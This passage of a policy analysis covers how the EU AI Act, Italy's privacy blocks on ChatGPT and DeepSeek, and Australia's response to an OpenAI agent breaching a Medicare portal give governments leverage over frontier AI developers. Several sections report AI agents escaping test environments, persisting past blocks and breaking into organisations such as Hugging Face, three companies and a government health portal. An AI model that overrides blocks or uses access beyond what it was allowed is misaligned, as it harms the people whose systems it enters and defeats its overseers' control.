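Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph describes three increasingly intrusive steps. The AI Office can first request documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

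Models released before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply. The AI Office will not start supervising them until August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). Few of them will still be near the frontier by then.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies the same 3 percent limit to companies that refuse information or access, although Christoph gives a limit of 1 percent for them.

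For the invented developer with $60 billion in revenue and a 40 percent margin, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, just under four weeks of worldwide profit. If the developer saw a 20 percent chance of that fine, its expected loss would be $360 million. To avoid that loss, it would readily pay for a $20 million test, but it would not hold back a model for a week at a cost of $460 million.

The power to restrict sales is the larger threat. If the EU provided 20 percent of the developer's revenue, the developer would make $4.8 billion a year in profit there. A 20 percent chance of losing that market for a year would have an expected cost of $960 million, enough to justify a delay of about two weeks.

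But restricting sales would also hurt European customers, so the threat to restrict them is credible only if those customers have a tolerable substitute. The Commission can impose a fine without taking anything away from those customers.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission had little capacity for this work. Before the new powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

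On 20 July the Commission adopted procedural rules for evaluating models, according to the law firm Sorainen. The Commission also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable, because his firm represents AI developers in Europe and dealt with the AI Office directly.

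Press reports that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety probably overstate its scrutiny. According to Mondaq, that number refers to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A separate set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies.

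The summer's incidents gave the office its first serious case. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to EU officials quoted by The Financial Express. They did so before the enforcement powers took effect, which suggests that the Act, or the prospect of its enforcement, had already given European officials a source of warnings that most buying countries lack.

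The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office had sent such requests to providers of the most advanced models worldwide, asking among other things whether their models ran in environments they could not break out of. The scientific panel had held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, and it met again on 23 November.

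KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November, but no official source has confirmed either claim. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any breach, fine or market restriction.

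Some people worry that the office will now focus too narrowly on such incidents. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews (2026) that enforcement should also cover fundamental rights and social harms, and should not follow the headlines. With so few staff, the office would have to move people from one kind of risk to work more on another.

### Whether developers apply EU rules worldwide

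In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to regulate foreign companies without a treaty. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already comply ask them to.

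Bradford named five conditions for the de facto effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the skill and authority to enforce their rules. Those rules must be stricter than other countries' rules. The target of the rules must be "inelastic", meaning that a company cannot escape them by moving elsewhere. The product must be "non-divisible", meaning that making a separate version for each market is impractical or too expensive.

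Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The market is large and the rules are strict. A developer cannot avoid its legal obligations on sales to Italians by moving its head office, but it can train its models almost anywhere. The AI Office has the legal authority but too few staff. The main dispute is over whether frontier models are divisible.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung judged that both forms were likely for parts of the Act, and that the de facto form was especially likely among large American companies selling "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. They also asked at what stage a company would have to split its product in two. A separate European version is cheap if the company can add paperwork or a filter at the end, but expensive if European rules affect the training data or the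 basic design. Anderljung now sits on the Act's scientific panel.

Their forecast covers only part of this question because they worked from the 2021 draft, and EU lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models later. Nobody can test their prediction about high-risk systems yet because the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027.

Schwab and colleagues describe a more recent dispute over whether companies need to vary only their paperwork between markets. It starts from the EU's 2018 privacy law, which led companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data. They then had little reason to keep weaker systems for other markets. People who doubt that the AI Act will spread in the same way accept that frontier models could be an exception if the EU requires changes early enough to influence a model's design. Others argue that the Code's safety measures already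 apply to the model itself, so signatories will follow them worldwide.

So far, the clearest changes concern transparency. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will put a hidden watermark in the text of future Claude models to comply with the Act, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Neither measure makes a dangerous model less dangerous, but the summaries also benefit people outside Europe, since anyone can read them. The watermark might also reach users everywhere, though Axios does not say whether Anthropic will limit it to Europe.

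Microsoft changed its internal governance and risk management, which is more closely related to safety, but Axios gives no details. It is also hard to credit the EU with developers' safety frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023, before the Act became law, and California has since required large developers to publish theirs. The Code may have made these policies harder to abandon, but there is no clear case of it causing a developer to delay a frontier model worldwide.

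Companies have also held products back from Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, citing an EU competition law. Meta excluded companies and individuals based in the EU from its licences for some Llama models that handle images, and blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation.

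Most of these decisions concerned privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act's safety duties. They are still evidence against the idea that AI products are indivisible, because a company can sell one version everywhere except Europe, at least for some months, though lost European sales limit how long it will wait.

### Training, internal use and models never sold in Europe

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, but two passages in the Act exclude work before a model goes on sale. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* identifies these as Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before release, and the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models still used for research, development or prototyping.

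Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that its requirements can apply while a model is still being developed. RGPD's *Article 55* shows that providers must assess and reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. A separate article requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will, which can happen during training.

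The passages are consistent if the duties depend on a sale but also cover earlier work. A developer that wants to sell in Europe must show how it handled the risks of developing the model. If it abandons the model or never offers it in the EU, the duties would not apply. On this reading, European officials could learn about the dangers of training, but perhaps only after the training is over.

The rules on internal use are even less settled. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, but then excludes models that developers use only for research before release.

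A company that uses an unreleased model to write the software behind its public chatbot is doing more than research, and the Commission could argue that this use is essential to the company's service. That argument would be harder to make about a model used only to design the next model's training runs, although that use may be more dangerous.

| Situation | Whether the Act's safety duties apply | What the Commission can withhold |
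|---|---|---|
| The developer is training a model that it plans to sell in the EU | Notice is due at the threshold; other duties are disputed until the sale | Permission to sell the finished model |
| The developer uses a model internally that it already sells in the EU | Probably, because the exemption covers work before release | Further sales of that model |
| The developer keeps a model for itself outside the EU | Probably not | Nothing connected with that model |
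| An unreleased model escapes and attacks a European organisation | Disputed | At most, permission to sell that model later |

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may settle some of this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. A weakness in the official's argument is that the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and a model that breaks into someone else's computers is not being offered for sale.

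The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and both companies had intended to keep their tests isolated. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would fit Article 55's reference to development. The Commission's case would be stronger still if any of the models was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a model is released.

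The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model covers only that model. If a developer keeps its most dangerous system in California and sells Europeans an older one, the Act gives the Commission no clear right to block the older one until inspectors can examine the newer one. National laws against hacking may apply if the newer system attacks a European company, but only after the damage is done.

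Virkkunen said in October that companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Withholding the system would protect Europeans from the product, but the developer could still use it internally.

### American pressure and what the EU changed

The US government treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. In August 2025, President Trump threatened countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory with tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. In December, his trade office threatened to restrict European service companies in the United States and named several, including Mistral. Bloomberg reports that Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic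 could increase the tension.

The threat to restrict chips is particularly serious for AI policy. A government that excludes an American model may want to run a substitute on its own machines, which would probably need American chips. Washington could therefore weaken the EU's alternative to American models during a dispute.

In July 2026 the EU relaxed part of the Act through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

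But the EU kept its duties on general-purpose models and the August 2026 date for enforcing them. It also gave the AI Office authority over applications that a developer builds on its own model. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes new bans, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

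American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the official explanation was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a pause. The delayed high-risk rules also apply to thousands of European businesses, so delaying another part of the law would have served Washington better if its main aim was to protect frontier developers.

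Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, sees the Act as a warning to other countries. In his view, the EU could once regulate foreign technology because few people in Washington paid attention, and enforcement against frontier developers is now politically fragile. The autumn requests weaken his argument only slightly, because a request for information places little burden on a developer and gives Washington little to retaliate against. A fine or a sales restriction would test his argument much better.

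### What smaller states have copied, and what they could

Schwab and colleagues studied how twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, regulate models that other countries build. They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each relevant provision separately. They covered four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. When a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject, they recorded that as a finding. Their data run to 30 July 2026, just before the EU's enforcement powers began.

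| Finding | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions on at least three of the four subjects | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions on all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision on each of the four | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions in binding law | 22 percent |
| Binding instruments that do not define general-purpose AI | three-quarters |
| Government bodies in the study whose mandates predate general-purpose AI | four-fifths |

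Other governments have therefore copied the topics the EU regulates more often than they have made their rules legally binding. Their prohibitions cover uses of AI systems almost four times as often as capabilities, so officials usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find.

South Korea has gone further than most. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires companies to identify and reduce risks from systems that pass the government's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. That fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so its reason to comply would be to keep its customers and its relationship with Seoul.

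Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that also sorts AI by risk, as the EU's law does. Schwab and colleagues describe the country as still legislating in 2026. The Senate's version would cap a company's fine at 2 percent of its group's revenue in Brazil or 50 million reais (roughly $9 million), whichever is lower. A developer that considered only one such fine would rather pay it than spend $20 million on testing.

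A smaller country could copy the EU's fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue, but it would have less influence on the developer. The invented developer makes $240 million a year in profit from the country that provides 1 percent of its revenue. A $1.8 billion fine would equal seven and a half years of that profit, so the developer would probably leave. A small state cannot credibly demand much more than its market is worth to the developer. It might be able to demand more as part of a group that sets common conditions, as the EU's members have done.

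A small state could more easily ask for work that developers have already done for the EU. As a condition of sale, it could require them to send it a copy of the safety report they gave the AI Office and to notify it of serious incidents by the same deadline. If this cost a developer $200,000 a year in lawyers and translation, complying would be worthwhile to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the $240 million. Developers might refuse to send security details to governments they do not trust, but a shortened report would still show the buyer which dangers the developer had found and what it had not tested.

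Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties on providers in the study. If they required the same reports as the EU, on the same deadlines, their few specialists could concentrate on reading the results and checking how the models behave in Kenyan and Nigerian hospitals or in languages that European evaluators are unlikely to test. But their rules would also share a gap in the AI Act, because a developer has no European report to copy for a model it has never offered in the EU.

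## Italy's blocks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek: one country closes its market

The European Commission has yet to shut an AI model out of the EU, but Italy has acted on its own against chatbots, using privacy law. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made some changes and returned within a month. But in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

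On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, according to the news agency AGI (*"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, 2023). Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Il Foglio (2023) explains that the authority's president issued the order alone under an urgency procedure. The order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month.

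The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages.

The Garante addressed its order to OpenAI and did not involve Italian internet providers. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and immediately told the Garante that it would cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

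On 11 April the Garante set conditions for OpenAI to meet by 30 April, according to its press release *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023). OpenAI had to explain more clearly how it used personal data, let people object to that use, and ask Italian users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had made its privacy policy more visible and given people in the EU a form to keep their data out of training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

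The later fine achieved much less. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) lists the lack of a legal basis for training among the violations. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante had already removed the decision from its website.

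The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had taken on that role for OpenAI, and it is still examining the company, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

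In March 2023 OpenAI had no such office, so any EU privacy authority could act against it. Today the Garante could normally take only emergency measures, which would apply only in Italy and last up to three months. Three months would have been long enough in 2023, when OpenAI gave in after four weeks.

### DeepSeek's refusal

DeepSeek's chatbot was downloaded millions of times within days in January 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind it what they did with personal data. They replied on 30 January, and the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data the same day.

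According to Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the companies had said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rejects this because the GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU. It also faults their privacy policy for being incomplete and available only in English. Romano adds that DeepSeek stored the data in China and had named no representative in the EU. The lawyer D'Ottavio points out in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that this order was definitive, while the 2023 order against OpenAI was provisional.

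| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's answer | Offered to cooperate | Denied that EU law applied |
| What it stood to lose | Italian subscribers, and perhaps customers elsewhere in the EU | Users of a free chatbot |
| What compliance required | Notices, forms and an age check | Accepting EU law and defending data storage in China |
| What it conceded to the Garante | Nearly everything on the list of conditions | Nothing in its reply |

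Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek publishes its Italian revenue, but OpenAI had more to lose. It was selling subscriptions and hoped to sell to European businesses. Other EU countries apply the same privacy law, and in mid-April 2023 their privacy authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

The invented developer has $60 billion in revenue and a 40 percent margin. If Italy provides 2 percent of that revenue, the developer makes $480 million a year in profit there, and a four-week block costs it about $37 million. If the rest of the EU provides another 18 percent, a one-in-ten chance of losing those countries for a year adds $432 million to the expected loss, nearly as much as the certain loss of Italy for a year. OpenAI may have been responding more to the risk of losing the rest of the EU than to the loss of Italy.

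DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an Italian company can run a copy on its own machines without sending data to China. The Garante's order protected users of the chatbot, but it gave DeepSeek little reason to change anything.

### What the ChatGPT block cost Italy

Within weeks of the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured its effect on software developers' output. They followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They compared the change in output in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days.

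The study's main measure was releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian developer who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a release fell by about half. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference. The study found no effect on developers who listed no organisation, or on broader measures of output.

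Releases are rare, so the halving amounted to an estimated loss of around a dozen a day. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, and on an average day 2.4 percent of such users published a release.

The study also found that Italians looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9 percent higher over the working week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the effort of getting around the block had caused the brief fall in output.

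They later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before and after the block. The 50 percent figure did not hold up as a measure of productivity. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block. ChatGPT's coding answers were often wrong in 2023, and beginners may have wasted time on them.

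*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, found a more lasting loss. It compared Italy with France and Portugal over 16 weeks, using data on 88,022 GitHub users. Output in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the four-week block. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

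The two studies reach different conclusions about beginners. They define beginners differently, and one measures how much people produced while the other mainly records whether they produced anything that day. Beginners might also manage for a few days and then get stuck, but neither study tests this. The 6.4 percent figure is probably the better guide to a block that lasts weeks, though output was clearly lower in the first and fourth weeks and close to normal in between.

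Both studies' averages include people who never used ChatGPT. If only a third of the developers used it, a 6.4 percent fall overall would mean a fall of about 19 percent among those who lost access. Some developers also still had a substitute, because the order did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Bonabi and colleagues found little sign that developers switched to Copilot, since output fell by about as much in the programming languages it supported as in those it did not.

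### Why a block would probably cost more now

Developers now give AI much more of the work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public code, tracked a set of projects in which AI tools sign their contributions. Excluding older kinds of bots, these signed contributions rose from 1.6 percent of activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. The figures don't include unlabeled code that people copy from a chatbot.

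Users' complaints during a block may overstate their loss, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them 20 percent of their time. The tools in that trial are now more than a year and a half old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

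A newer study, Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, matched outages at AI companies with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of normal. It was still 66 percent two days later and rebounded on the third day. Arbitrage programs already in use kept trading at their usual rate.

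This is a narrow field of research. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or gave them up. People can wait for an outage to end, but they could not postpone work throughout an indefinite block, so more of it would be lost unless they found another model.

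Wu's trading programs kept running because they do not use a language model while they trade. Many newer products do use one as they run. The Nairobi hospital's software, for example, sends every file to a model, so a block that covered the API would stop its summaries the same day. The 2023 order mostly did not affect OpenAI's API customers, which limited how much it hurt Italy and OpenAI.

### Using a block to demand safety

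The changes OpenAI made in 2023 cost it little, and none concerned catastrophic risk. The Garante did challenge one part of the model's development, the legal basis for training it. But OpenAI responded with an opt-out form and did not have to retrain or withdraw the model. The Rome court did not decide whether the training had a legal basis.

The same threat would do little to make a developer meet a costly demand. If the invented developer sees a 20 percent chance of losing the Italian market for a year, its expected loss is $96 million, which would justify delaying a new model by only about a day and a half.

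Italy would also need a different law to block a model over safety risks, because the GDPR protects personal data, and a model could help someone build a weapon without misusing any. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the most capable models, so Italy cannot easily add its own safety test. Kenya and Australia are outside the EU and could ban the sale of a model by law unless its developer proves that independent testers examined it before its first internal use.

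A government then has to be able to enforce the ban. OpenAI blocked users in Italy itself, but a company that rejects the country's authority will not. The government would need power over app stores, cloud companies and internet providers, and even then it could not recall open-weight models that people had downloaded. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor, which can be used to get around a block, on their devices. A block would therefore restrict banks and hospitals more than a criminal working from home, who may be the person the government is most worried about.

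The country's own loss can easily exceed the developer's. Suppose it has 300,000 programmers who each produce $60,000 worth of work a year. If their output fell by 6.4 percent for four weeks, the country would lose about $89 million, more than twice the developer's $37 million in lost profit. Programmers are also only some of the users. A good substitute would reduce the country's loss, so a government should arrange one before it makes the threat.

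Italy's threat was credible in 2023 partly because the Garante acted first and bargained afterwards. The Garante is independent of the government, and its job is to enforce privacy law, regardless of the effect on programmers. A minister who answers to angry businesses would find it harder to hold out. A country wanting to make a similar threat over safety could give an independent regulator the power to suspend a model after a serious incident and set the terms for its return.

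Those terms would have to stay modest. OpenAI took 17 days to satisfy the Garante, and a developer could provide an incident report and its test results at least as quickly.

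## Australia after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) got into an Australian government health website. The agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so Australia had no product to ban, whereas Italy could order ChatGPT off its market because OpenAI was offering it to Italians. OpenAI did not learn what the agent had done until August.

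### From the intrusion to the announcement

Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, has a portal where researchers look up combined statistics on medical services. The intrusion happened during "internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria (Mediafax, *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*).

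Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It entered the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States) and retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

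| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it from New York | 5 |

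OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Australian government systems had not detected it, and Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The company then waited at least 29 days before telling Australia. It wrote to an inbox for public reports of security problems, and Services Australia's staff got to the email about 36 hours later. OpenAI had more direct contacts in the government. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that in August 2025 the company told the department in advance that it would open an Australian office. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' stories,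 says Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

While OpenAI waited, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness. According to Head Topics, Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said AI had cut the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, 29 days is a very long time to leave a government unaware. Services Australia then added to the delay by not telling the national cyber security coordinator or Australia's AI Safety Institute for nine days.

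### What remains in dispute

OpenAI and the government agree that there is no sign the agent reached patient records, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Accounts of other details are less consistent. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. But Mediafax and MTV Uutiset's *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä* both report that OpenAI's later apology listed credentials among the things its models retrieved. The company may have learned more between the two statements.

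The agent also visited websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to MTV Uutiset, OpenAI said the agent took actions it had no permission for while seeking data from the Victorian department. The tabled documents also describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute.

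A rapid review by Australian agencies may have resolved these points, but the government published only the review's 18 recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government could not release the full report for national security reasons.

### Other organisations that models entered

In the July attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI's agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins at three companies by checking the logs of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left the test systems connected to the internet, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*.

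Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during testing in May. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, Google is at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

None of these intrusions depended on the victim being a customer. Researchers reach the Medicare portal over the internet, so Australia would have been just as exposed if it had banned every OpenAI product a year earlier. A country that decides not to buy frontier AI can still be harmed by a model that isn't for sale yet. Its government then has to rely on the powers it would use against any foreigner who causes damage in the country.

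### Criminal and civil law

Australia did not prosecute OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made a report itself, and OpenAI's being overseas did not stop the case at this stage.

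Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but it is unclear whether OpenAI committed a crime. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, while Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked. Hacking offences commonly require that a person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend what its model did and learned of it two months later. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

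The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors would have to show that a company was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, and that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. They would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the agent to enter the portal. Lawyers would instead argue over what counts as reasonable, such as whether the company watched its tests as they ran.

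OpenAI's executives and test records are mostly in the United States, so Australia would need American help to obtain evidence or extradite anyone. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so an offence that exists only in Australian law may not qualify. Australia could more easily collect a fine from a company with an office and customers in the country.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines would work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). He thinks AI companies are too rich for a fine to hurt and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Suppose better monitoring would cost the invented developer with $60 billion in revenue $50 million a year, and without it there is a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that leads to an Australian fine. Monitoring would be cheaper only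 if the fine exceeded $500 million. If Australia provides 1 percent of the developer's revenue, a fine that large would exceed two years of its Australian profit, and the company might leave the country rather than pay. A prison sentence is harder to treat as a business expense, but an executive who never travels to Australia may not fear it much.

A civil claim would have recovered little, because the government's losses were mainly the cost of investigating the incident and securing the portal. The government does not appear to have sued, and OpenAI offered some compensation anyway by promising funding for Australian cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

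### Evidence and the Sydney hearing

The minister for government services tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They came from the government's files, so they show what OpenAI told officials but do not include the company's internal records of the agent's work. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in its first email, but the review's findings are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it handed over.

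An Australian parliamentary committee has no practical way to make someone in California testify. Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025 for other intrusions. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts, which he called "not good enough". He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood what had happened.

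KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* gives an early example of the new practice. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests and had warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases, but the committee had only the company's word for this.

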